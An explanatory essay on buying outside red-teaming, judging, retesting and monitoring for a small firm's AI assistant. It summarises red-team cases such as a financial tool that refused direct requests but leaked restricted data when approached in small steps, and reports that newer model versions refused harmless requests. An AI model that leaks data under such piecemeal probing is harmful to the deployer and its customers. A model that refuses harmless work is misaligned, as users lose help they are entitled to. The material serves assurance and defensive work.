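A red-team report is most useful as a list of demonstrated faults. If the list is empty, the agency has learned only that these testers, with this access, found no faults in the time it paid for. That result is stronger evidence if a skilled team spent two weeks on the test than if a junior tester ran a standard script for an afternoon, so the agency needs to know who did the testing, how they did it and how long they spent.

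### When software does the scoring

Nobody wants to read 10,000 transcripts, so testers often use a language model as a judge. Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, then:

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 1% of outputs are real failures and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. On 10,000 outputs it would produce these results:

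| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.9% of outputs, almost four times the true failure rate, and under a quarter of the outputs it flags are real failures. This happens despite its high accuracy because acceptable outputs outnumber failures by 99 to one, so even a small error rate on acceptable outputs produces more false flags than there are real failures.

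A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. For failures, it is:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the figures above, it returns the true rate of 1%. But the tester has to estimate Se and Sp by having people label some of the outputs, and when failures are rare, small errors in these estimates change the result a lot. If the tester put specificity at 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. At 0.96 it would be below zero. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate judge, about 200 labelled outputs were enough to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots, but it is far too wide to tell whether a fault occurs in 1% or 2% of conversations.

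A small deployer will usually find it simpler to have a person read all the flagged outputs. At a minute each, the 387 take less than seven hours. Reading them removes the false alarms but does not find the ten failures that the judge passed. The tester could also read a random sample of 300 passed outputs. If all 300 were fine, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on missed failures at 1% of the 9,613 passed outputs, or about 96, which is more than the 90 failures that the judge caught.

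A clean result from an automated judge is weaker evidence than one from careful people. If the judge flags nothing in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n × Se), where Se is the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags. With a sensitivity of 0.5, 5,000 clean trials are consistent with up to 120 failures in 100,000 conversations, compared with 60 if the judge caught every failure.

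### How reliable the judges are

Some researchers have compared an AI judge's verdicts with people's and published the full counts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past work, used a human annotator to check 1,710 verdicts by Claude Sonnet 3.5, half on replies that drew on the memory and half on replies that did not. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, used people to label 500 replies without seeing the judge's answers. The last column below applies each judge's error rates to a system that fails 1% of the time, assuming the rates stay the same.

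| Outputs checked | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were real | Flags that would be real at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, 855 without memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 69% | 17% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, 855 with memory | 0.99 | 0.83 | 61% | 6% |
| *SARSteer*, 500 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 81% | 7% |

These judges missed few unsafe replies but raised many false alarms. With memory, they missed only two unsafe replies, but 112 of their 287 flags were wrong. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false alarms were for replies in which the model refused a dangerous request and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A lettings assistant could set off the same kind of false alarm by telling a tenant not to touch the boiler and explaining why.

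The safety of ordinary advice seems harder to judge than that of violent content. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six AI judges 300 questions and answers in English about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores, visas and hiring. They also gave them 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. Pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was safe 74% of the time for the advice group and 92% of the time for the violent group.

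The 74% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because judges can often agree by chance. Two judges who each called 90% of answers safe at random would agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore correct for chance, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The corrected figure was 0.60 for the violent group and −0.04 for advice. One judge called most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it at all, so part of the disagreement was about what "safe" means. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels for checking which judge was right, and all the answers came from a single model.

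Agreement on advice was higher (0.54) when the question was whether the answer explained itself, which a judge can check against the text. The lettings agency should therefore ask a judge whether the assistant booked a same-day visit and gave the gas emergency number, rather than whether the reply is safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined one judge more closely and found it better at detecting appropriate content than at detecting that something was missing. This is worrying for the agency, because its worst failure is a polite reply that omits the emergency number.

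The bleakest results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers ran automated attacks on four models and had people label 6,642 of the outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four specialised safety judges did only slightly better than guessing. Panels of judges did not solve the problem, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. But the result describes hard cases, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) harmful, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share.

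For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 outputs, again including many that automated judges had disagreed on. They found 108 ambiguous. On the other 132, one AI judge matched the human label 103 times and another 102 times.

Some evidence also favours the AI judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people rated 80 examples for severity on a five-point scale. The judges gave the same rating as a person 87% of the time for final responses. The correlation between the judges' scores and people's was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 between people. With 80 examples, that difference could easily be chance, but the judges clearly agreed with people more often than they would have by guessing.

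Human judges are imperfect too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts agreed least about boundaries and disclaimers, apparently because they held different views of what an AI should do. At the agency, two repairs managers may well disagree about whether a dripping ceiling can wait until morning. They need to settle that before the test so that whoever judges the answers has an agreed standard to apply.

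Many of these judges are small or dated models, and a current one may do much better. The buyer still needs error rates for the judge the tester used, measured on the buyer's own kind of output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that a report state whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many human-labelled examples the correction is based on, and how uncertain the judge's error rates are. An earlier joint exercise by the same group of government institutes, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), adds a useful check, which is to see whether the verdicts change when the tester changes the judge model, the wording of its instructions or their language.

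Running the same judge twice is a weaker check. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored 57 outputs twice under identical settings and gave the same risk level 88% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16, probably because nearly every output got the same level.

### Whether another tester would agree

Two competent testers could give the lettings assistant very different scores. They might send different messages, count tries differently or use different judges, and the choice of judge alone can reverse a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers can each defeat exactly half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second. The reported success rates are 0.60 and 0.46, so a buyer would wrongly conclude that the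 second system is safer.

The same problem affects claims that automated red teaming finds more than human red teaming, or the reverse. Software can make thousands of attempts for the price of a day of a specialist's time, but each attempt can produce a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights a case in which an automated method that made up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A fair comparison between people and software would use the same system, goals and budget, and people would check every claimed success. Without those conditions, a vendor's claim that its tool found five times as many problems as a human team is little help in choosing between them.

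Software is the cheaper way to repeat known tests after each change, but a person who has worked in lettings may think of a fraud that isn't in any test library. When CheckMate took part in the Singapore pilot, ready-made prompts measured robustness poorly, which suggests that red-teaming should not rely on a standard library alone.

The agency can check its tester by asking the vendor to plant ten faults in the test copy, such as a wrong emergency number or a missing rule about who pays, and counting how many the tester finds. This would give a rough estimate of the share of faults found, one of the four factors in the chain. If the tester found six, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 88%, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Finding one or none would still suggest that the tester misses most faults. A cheaper option is to have a second firm score 50 of the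 first firm's transcripts without seeing the verdicts.

### When the measure itself is wrong

Testers can also carry out a test correctly but use a poor measure. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined 18 AI governance tools, ranging from guidance and questionnaires to software. Governments and international bodies had published or promoted most of them. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised as unsuitable for many AI systems. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is the four-fifths rule, the American hiring test that Mind Interview used in Singapore.

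The four-fifths rule shows how a measure can mislead outside its original setting. Suppose the lettings assistant handles urgent repairs correctly for 95% of tenants who are fluent in English and 77% of those who are not. The ratio is 0.81, so the assistant passes. Yet its failure rate is 23% for tenants who are not fluent, more than four times the 5% rate for those who are.

Kaye and Dixon's finding shows that official backing does not guarantee a sound method, but it does not mean that 39% of the tests on sale today are faulty. They chose the 18 tools rather than sampling them at random, and did not set out to cover tools from industry or universities. Their research ended in October 2023, before many current products existed. A tool can also mention a measure without using it badly, and nobody counted any harmful decisions that followed.

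### Who owns the testing tools

A small deployer may test its application with software that a model developer owns. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software evaluates and red-teams applications built on language models. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and to continue the free open-source version. The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions.

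SecurityWeek, a trade publication, tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Thirteen involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. That count covers AI companies of any kind, so it does not show how many testing vendors have lost their independence.

Testing that comes with the platform could help small deployers, who might otherwise do none. But if OpenAI's software tests an assistant that runs on OpenAI's model, this is not a third-party check. An outside firm can still inspect the open-source version, change it and run it for a client, and it remains a third party even though a developer controls the main version of the tool. The judge is often a model from one of the same few developers, which may create a similar tie. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that models can favour their own outputs.

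Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluator is free from undue influence by the developer and by the supplier of the testing infrastructure, and can also repeat the tests and keep them going. The agency can protect its own ability to repeat and continue the tests with a contract that gives it the test messages, the scoring rules and the full transcripts. Another firm can then run the same test next year, even if the first firm's software has changed owners.

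## After the report: repairs, model changes and monitoring

Suppose the tester's report lists one serious fault: the lettings assistant books a routine visit for one in twelve messages about gas. The agency cannot retrain the model, and its vendor may not be able to either. Fine-tuning lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, but in May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Some developers publish models that anyone can retrain, but the work needs specialists. The agency therefore has to fix the fault by changing the system around the model.

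### Repairs without retraining

| Repair | At the agency | Who can usually make it | New fault to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Any smell of gas means giving the emergency number at once | Agency or vendor | Questions about gas bills become emergencies |
| Add a filter | Separate software looks for gas-related words and shows the number | Vendor | The filter misses misspellings |
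| Cut permissions | No job above £300 without a person's approval | Vendor | Urgent repairs wait for approval |
| Add human review | Staff read every booking | Agency | Nobody reads the 2 a.m. bookings until nine |
| Narrow the use | The assistant no longer handles gas or heating | Agency with vendor | Tenants ring a phone line that nobody answers |
| Withdraw the assistant | Tenants phone the office again | Agency | The old missed calls return |

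Testers' advice to clients draws on the same list. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, describes several anonymised cases in its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). Testers could get one client's AI tutor to discuss subjects unsuitable for its students. Cobalt recommended stricter checks on what users type, filters on the replies and better instructions. Another client's fraud-detection tool revealed personal details and part of the layout of its database, and the remedy included giving the model access only to the data it needed. A third tool, for analysing financial data, refused direct requests for restricted information but revealed it when the tester worked towards it in small steps. Cobalt advised tighter limits on what the tool could access.

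Changing the assistant's instructions is the cheapest repair, but it works only if the model follows them. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit whatever the model does, so a prankster who persuades the assistant to order a £2,000 boiler still cannot get the order through. The limit should also keep working if the model changes. Changing the assistant's permissions will not make it recognise "a funny smell by the cooker" as a possible gas leak. For that fault, the agency might show the gas emergency number at the top of every conversation, which costs almost nothing and does not depend on the model.

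### When a repair causes another fault

When City Developments fixed the leak of restricted figures in its chatbot, the chatbot also stopped explaining its reasoning. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, measured similar side effects in two small open models. Each model did three kinds of task, with 30 cases of each, under five versions of the instructions. One version added general rules to the request. With those rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 22 of 30 tests of extracting data in a fixed format, up from 4. But when it had to answer questions from supplied documents, with citations, it passed 9 of 30, down from 26.

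The same rules slightly improved the other model, Llama 3, on the document questions, from 19 passes to 22. Commey also tried guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task, but both models still did worse on those questions than with the original instructions. The models are old and small, Commey wrote both the instructions and the tests, and each case ran only once per version. So the experiment shows that a sensible-looking rule can worsen a model's results on other tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens in commercial products.

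An agency that adds a house rule after every complaint may also gradually make the model less likely to follow the existing rules. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts containing between one and 19 requirements. Compliance with the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the lists grew.

A retest has to show that the fault has gone and that the repair broke nothing else. Showing that the fault has gone may take more messages than a buyer expects. If the assistant mishandles one gas message in twelve and the vendor changes nothing, it still has a 35% chance, (11/12)¹², of handling twelve independent messages correctly. With 35 messages, the chance of handling them all correctly falls below 5%. Some of the test messages should be new, because the vendor may have fitted the repair to the examples in the report.

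For the second part, the tester reruns messages that the assistant used to handle correctly, such as questions about gas bills. It helps to send each one several times because a model can answer the same message differently on different days. Testers used to limit this variation by setting a model's "temperature" to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its newer models reject any such change. A buyer should ask before signing whether the price includes a retest.

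### How often clients repair what testers find

The best figures on repair come from conventional penetration testing, and most of them come from one seller, Cobalt. It supplies its customers' results to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, which analyses them for a joint annual report. The *State of Pentesting Report 2025* covers more than 16,000 tests at more than 2,700 organisations over ten years, and the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The table also includes a median repair time from Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*.

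| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| All findings repaired | 48% | 52% |
| Serious findings repaired | 69% | 86% at the typical organisation |
| Serious findings from AI tests repaired | 21% | 38% |
| Median time to repair serious findings | 37 days | 39 days |
| Share of AI findings rated serious | 32% | 32% |
| Share of all findings rated serious | 13% | 12% |

The 86% and the 52% are compatible because the first is the median repair rate across organisations, while the second is the share of all organisations' pooled findings that were repaired. If six firms each repair nine of ten findings and four firms each repair 20 of 50, the median firm has repaired 90%, but the pooled rate is 134 out of 260, or 52%. Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, gives this explanation in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report*, although he describes the pooled figure as covering only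 high-risk findings. Cyentia's own summary applies it to all findings, which fits better with the previous year's 48% and 69%.

In the 2025 report, organisations with 100 or fewer staff took a median of 27 days to repair serious findings, compared with 61 days for those with more than 5,000. This is only partly encouraging for a 40-person agency, because it has to wait for its vendor to make the repair, whereas a small software company can correct its own code the same afternoon.

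Repair times also vary widely between organisations. Cyentia measures each organisation's half-life, the time it takes to repair half of its high-risk findings. The best performers need 10 days and the slowest tenth need 249. Managers may not know which group their organisation is in. In the accompanying survey of 450 security staff and leaders, 57% of senior executives thought their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners.

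AI applications had the lowest repair rate of any kind of test in both years, even after the rise from 21% to 38%. Cobalt's 2025 report on AI gives them the shortest average repair time for serious findings, 19 days, but that average leaves out the 79% that nobody repaired. Cobalt suggests that clients fix the easy faults and cannot fix those that depend on the model's supplier. That is plausible, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. In the AI tests of 2024, the most common finding was SQL injection (19% of findings), in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. Another 10% were stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that later runs in another user's browser. Both are old weaknesses in ordinary software, and whoever maintains the application can repair them without touching the model.

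Cobalt profits if readers conclude that they need more testing, and its AI report ends by offering its own services. In its 2026 figures, organisations that take what it calls a programmatic approach, meaning continuous testing rather than an annual test for compliance, are 4.5 times as likely to repair critical findings within three days. But testing again does not repair faults that are already known, and these organisations may also have larger budgets and more skilled staff, which would speed up repairs anyway.

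The data come from customers who chose to pay for a test, so small deployers in general may do worse. The data also count findings, while the four-factor chain introduced earlier measures harm, so applying them to the chain gives only a rough guide. Replacing the illustrative 50% repair rate with 38% lowers the share of harm prevented from 17% to 13%, and using 21% lowers it to 7%.

### How a test result expires

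A repaired system can change again when the AI company retires the underlying model, often within two years of release. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. It told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and shut the model down on 30 November. It recommended Sonnet 5.5, which was three versions newer, as the replacement. An assessment of an assistant built on Sonnet 4.5 does not cover the same assistant running on Sonnet 5.5.

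OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it can retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Its schedule gives only three months, from October 2026 to January 2027, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Companies that host other firms' models may set shorter periods, and DigitalOcean gives 14 days by default. These notices go to the developer's or host's direct customers, so the agency will hear only if its vendor passes the news on. On some platforms, the first sign may be that a workflow stops working. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that any workflow still using either of two retired models would fail.

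A breakdown is noticeable, but a model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in June 2026 the company updated "chat-latest", a name that always points to the newest model of one type. A vendor that uses such a name gets a new model without doing anything. Behaviour can also change without a new model. In January 2026, OpenAI altered the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT by rewriting its instructions, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

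Several teams have measured how much a model's behaviour differs between versions. *RefusalBench* (2026) took 141 requests based on those of biology researchers and put each one five times to three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same requests. Version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of which were harmless. A deployer that saw no change in refusals after the first update would have had no warning of the change after the second.

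Newer versions of a model can also be more harmful. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to their successors, and had people rate the replies. All three work for Appen, which sells data labelling and model evaluation. They report that harmful replies became more common in the newer GPT and Claude models, by 8% and 10%, and less common in the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. But the rates they give for each generation imply larger rises, from 4–7% to 26–27% for GPT and from under 3% to nearly 20% for Claude. Both sets of figures show a rise for these two models, but its size is unclear. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, so part of the rise may be a side effect of more helpful answers.

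*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, two generations of Meta's open models, the share of harmless requests refused rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes that a model family tends to behave similarly from one generation to the next. That helps when choosing a supplier, but individual answers can change even if the average doesn't.

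In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how well a passage answered a search query, and compared the grades with people's. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% with one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% with another. Even updates that improved average results made some answers worse. When Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5, the newer version misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly.

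That study also matters for retests scored by an AI judge. If the judge has changed since the first test, a better score may not mean the assistant has improved. The tester should keep the same judge or have the new one rescore the old transcripts.

Model updates are especially likely to worsen behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify. Yang and colleagues checked 60 requirements across three tasks and found that behaviour got worse in 22.9% of cases when a new version replaced an old one. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements left out of the prompt. After one update, GPT-4o became 14% less likely to mention customer support information, which nobody had told it to do. If the lettings assistant gives the emergency number without being told to, the agency should add that instruction to the house rules. Given the drawbacks of long lists, it should add only the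 few most important requirements and test for the others.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that works across models to predict which answers an update will make worse. Such a signal would let organisations test only those answers.

Other changes come from the deployer's side. Vendors often put a model inside agent software that gives it tools and manages its steps. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside several such programs, and both refusals and successful attacks changed. Safety got worse in some set-ups that scored higher on a science test and in some that scored lower, so checking that the assistant still does its job well cannot replace a safety retest. Users also change. If the agency takes on a block of flats for overseas students, their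 messages may be very different from the old repair requests in the test set.

### Deciding when to retest

A small deployer cannot repeat the full purchased test after every change, but it can keep a small set of messages and run it often. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, which is few enough to run after each change. The lettings agency could draw them from the first tester's work and its own complaints log, and tie them to particular events:

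| Event | How the agency would know | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, its instructions or the software around it | A contract term requiring notice | The whole set |
| The agency changes a house rule | It made the change | The whole set, because rules can interfere |
| The assistant gains a new power, such as issuing refunds | The agency approves it | The whole set, plus new attacks on that power |
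| Contractors or charges change | Staff update the list | Bookings and questions about who pays |
| A new group of tenants arrives | Lettings staff | New messages in those tenants' own words |
| A tenant complains or has a narrow escape | The complaints log | That fault and similar ones |
| Three months pass without any of these | The calendar | A short set, starting with gas |

The last row covers changes that nobody announced. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, also uses a quarterly cycle.

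The agency needs to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) argues that noticing a change is of little use without a rule for what happens next. It proposes written requirements with measurable thresholds, tests grouped by risk, and a gate that holds back an update if any group misses its threshold. The agency might require the assistant to pass every gas message and correctly answer 95% of the questions about who pays. If it failed a gas message, it would stop taking gas reports and show the phone number until the vendor had fixed the fault.

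Grouping results by risk keeps a good average from hiding a dangerous change. Suppose the old version failed 10 of 200 messages and the new one fails eight. If six of those eight are new failures and two of those six concern gas, the agency should not accept the update, even though the total fell. Identifying new failures requires the old result for each message, which is another reason to insist on full transcripts.

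Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on several Claude models, running each of 25 coding prompts three to five times. One piece of database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but it could equally have been ordinary variation between runs. They set their thresholds by intuition, and they acknowledge that strict thresholds cause false alarms while loose ones miss real faults. The method also works only if the deployer can refuse an update. The agency often cannot, so its gate has to control what the assistant may do rather than which model it runs on.

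Organisations should keep a copy of their test set outside any vendor's product. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its hosted testing tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and directed users to Promptfoo. A spreadsheet of messages, correct responses and past results will stay usable longer than most testing tools.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

Unlike retests, which use messages written in advance, monitoring looks at real use, so it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A provider might scan the assistant's conversations and bookings, flag those that look wrong and send alerts to the agency. The agency then has to act on the alerts, and a well-known security failure shows how that can go wrong.

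In late 2013, criminals stole details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, a large American retailer, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. Senate Commerce Committee staff reconstructed the events from press coverage and expert analysis in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They wrote it before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details are uncertain.

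The attackers first got into Target's network on 12 November. Monitoring software that Target had bought from FireEye raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed the program that would send the data out. Target's Symantec antivirus software had detected suspicious activity on the same server around two days earlier. On 2 December, the attackers updated their program, setting off further alerts, and began sending the data out. Target's security team did not act on any of the alerts. It had also turned off the feature that would have deleted the malicious program automatically. The company learned of the theft on 12 December, from the US Department of Justice, and removed most of the malicious software three days later.

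Detection therefore worked, and the first FireEye alerts came two days before any data left. An outside assessor had also certified Target as compliant with the payment-card industry's security standard in September, about two months before the break-in. Such a certificate covers a company's compliance on the date of the assessment, and that compliance can lapse soon afterwards.

The FireEye alert that Target's security team failed to act on had the generic label "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team could have taken it for a false alarm if the system produced many. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on the security news site DataBreaches.net, quotes experts who told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned off automatic deletion, which sometimes flagged harmless data and could halt a company's email and web traffic. At Neiman Marcus,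 another retailer that was breached, staff dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false.

The lettings agency would get far fewer alerts. If its assistant handles 20,000 conversations a year and fails in 1% of them, the automated judge from the earlier example would raise about 774 alerts a year, or 15 a week, of which three or four would be real failures. One person could read a week's alerts in a quarter of an hour, provided that the agency assigns someone the task and arranges holiday cover.

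Reading alerts once a week does not help a tenant who smells gas on a Saturday night. The agency can let the software respond to gas reports by itself, which Target's team chose not to do with its own software. A false alarm at Target could have stopped the company's email, but a false alarm about gas only shows a tenant a phone number they did not need. The response should be automatic when the harm is serious and a false alarm would do little harm. Alerts about disputed bills can wait until Monday.

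A monitoring contract should therefore settle several things beyond what the provider will look for:

- who receives an alert, and who receives it when that person is away;
- what evidence comes with it, which should include the conversation and the booking as well as a label;
- what the provider may do alone, such as pausing the assistant;
- how soon the agency must reply, and what happens if it does not.

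It is also worth sending a false alert now and then, without warning, to see whether anybody responds.

Managed detection and response services sell some of this for ordinary computer security. The provider's staff watch a client's systems around the clock, investigate alerts and, under some contracts, disconnect infected machines themselves. This should solve much of the handover problem for a firm without security staff. The Target breach shows why a small firm might need such a service. The attackers got in with a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor. According to investigators cited by the Senate staff, Fazio relied on a free anti-malware program meant for home users, which did not scan continuously. The Senate staff thought real-time monitoring might have caught the infected email.

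There seems to be no independent study of whether these monitoring services reduce harm at small firms. Sellers can compare their customers with other companies, but firms that pay for monitoring are probably more careful in other ways. A convincing study would follow similar small firms with and without the service, count incidents in each group, and record how often an alert led to action in time. Monitoring AI assistants is newer still. Providers would have to recognise a badly handled repair request, which is harder to define than known malicious software.

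## Whether hired expertise replaces or builds competence

When a monitoring service sends the lettings agency an alert, staff who know little about language models have to judge whether it matters. Hired expertise may be able to replace that missing knowledge, in which case the agency needs only a budget. But if it works well only alongside knowledge the buyer already has, many small deployers will get little for their money.

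### Substitution and complementarity

Let k stand for what a deployer already knows about checking AI systems. The value of a purchased check is then:

V(k) = harm prevented with the check − harm prevented without it

If hired expertise substitutes for a deployer's own, an outside check has at least as much value for a deployer with no expertise as for one with some. If the two are complements, the value of the check rises with the deployer's expertise. In either case, the deployer may also learn from the check, which it has done if its own expertise is greater after the tester leaves than it was before.

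The four-factor chain shows how each hypothesis could hold for a different purchase. In the invented figures below, the tester always finds 60% of the harm in scope. Working alone, a deployer with little expertise would find 10%, one with some expertise 30%, and one with its own testing team 55%. The deployer with little expertise puts 40% of all harm in scope, gets 30% of what is found repaired, and keeps 50% of the repairs valid. For the deployer with some expertise, the shares are 70%, 50% and 80%.

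| Buyer and purchase | Prevented without it | Prevented with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little expertise, test only | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Some expertise, test only | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| Own testing team, test only | 0.154 | 0.168 | 0.014 |
| Little expertise, and the seller also handles scope, repairs and retests | 0.006 | 0.168 | 0.162 |

A test alone is worth almost three times as much to the deployer with some expertise as to the one with little, because the former acts on more of what the tester finds. Outside testing therefore complements in-house expertise at these levels, but it becomes a substitute once the buyer has a testing team that would have found most of the faults anyway. The full service in the last row is also a substitute, since a buyer with some expertise would gain only 0.084 from it. That row is optimistic, though, because no seller can order the agency's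 vendor to fix anything, and only the agency can say which errors it will tolerate.

To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need to measure what a few hundred deployers know, have hired testers check the assistants of a random half, and send every deployer's assistant the same hidden test messages a year later. If hired expertise complements in-house knowledge, the checks would reduce failures most among the deployers that knew most at the start. To measure learning, researchers could ask staff to diagnose an unfamiliar fault after the testers had left.

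Such a trial would have to be large. If half the firms are knowledgeable and half are not, it takes about four times as many firms to detect a difference in effect between the halves as to detect an average effect of the same size. There seems to be no such trial for AI assurance, so the evidence has to come from theory, other regulated industries and trials of other kinds of hired help.

### Absorptive capacity

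Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the classic case for complementarity in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper about how firms use outside research. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that it depends mostly on related knowledge the firm already has, because people learn by connecting new things to what they know. Some of that knowledge is about the firm itself, such as its routines and its dealings with suppliers, which a newly hired expert lacks. Absorptive capacity is also cumulative, so a firm that neglects a subject early may later fail to notice what it is missing.

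If the tester reports that the assistant loses track of the house rules in long conversations, someone who knows nothing about language models may dismiss this as a technicality. A colleague who knows the tenants will see that the longest conversations are with people whose heating has been off for a week. Turning the finding into a decision, such as passing every conversation to a person after 20 messages, takes a little of both kinds of knowledge.

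Cohen and Levinthal were writing about research and development, where outside knowledge is often hard to understand. A tester can make its findings much easier to use by writing plainly and showing the failed conversations, so how much a buyer needs to know depends partly on the seller. A firm that hires out a task may also lose the knowledge that came from doing it. Reitzig and Wagner (2010) called this a hidden cost of outsourcing "through forgetting", and wrote that little was known about whether such costs exist.

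### The nuclear industry's intelligent customer

UK nuclear regulation includes a similar idea. A company licensed to run a nuclear site may contract out much of its work, including safety analysis, but it must remain an "intelligent customer". According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), this means the company must know when it needs outside work, specify that work, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result.

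The guide rests on seven principles. The licence holder should:

- keep enough competent people in its own organisation to control safety at all times;
- remain accountable for everything its contractors do;
- have a policy on which work to keep and which to buy, with safety taking priority over commercial considerations;
- have an intelligent customer for all contracted work that could affect nuclear safety;
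- hire only contractors with the competence and resources for the job;
- make sure that contractors' staff, including subcontractors, understand how their work affects safety;
- check that the work meets the required standard in practice.

Legally binding licence conditions support these principles. One requires the licensee to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. Another requires everyone whose work may affect nuclear safety, including suppliers' staff abroad, to be suitably qualified and experienced.

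The people who keep control do not all have to be employees. ONR accepts "embedded contractors", whom the licence holder trains and who work under its arrangements as its own staff do. It never counts the company that designed the reactor as an embedded contractor, however long it stays involved. By the same logic, the lettings agency could count a part-time adviser as part of its own team, but not the vendor that built the assistant.

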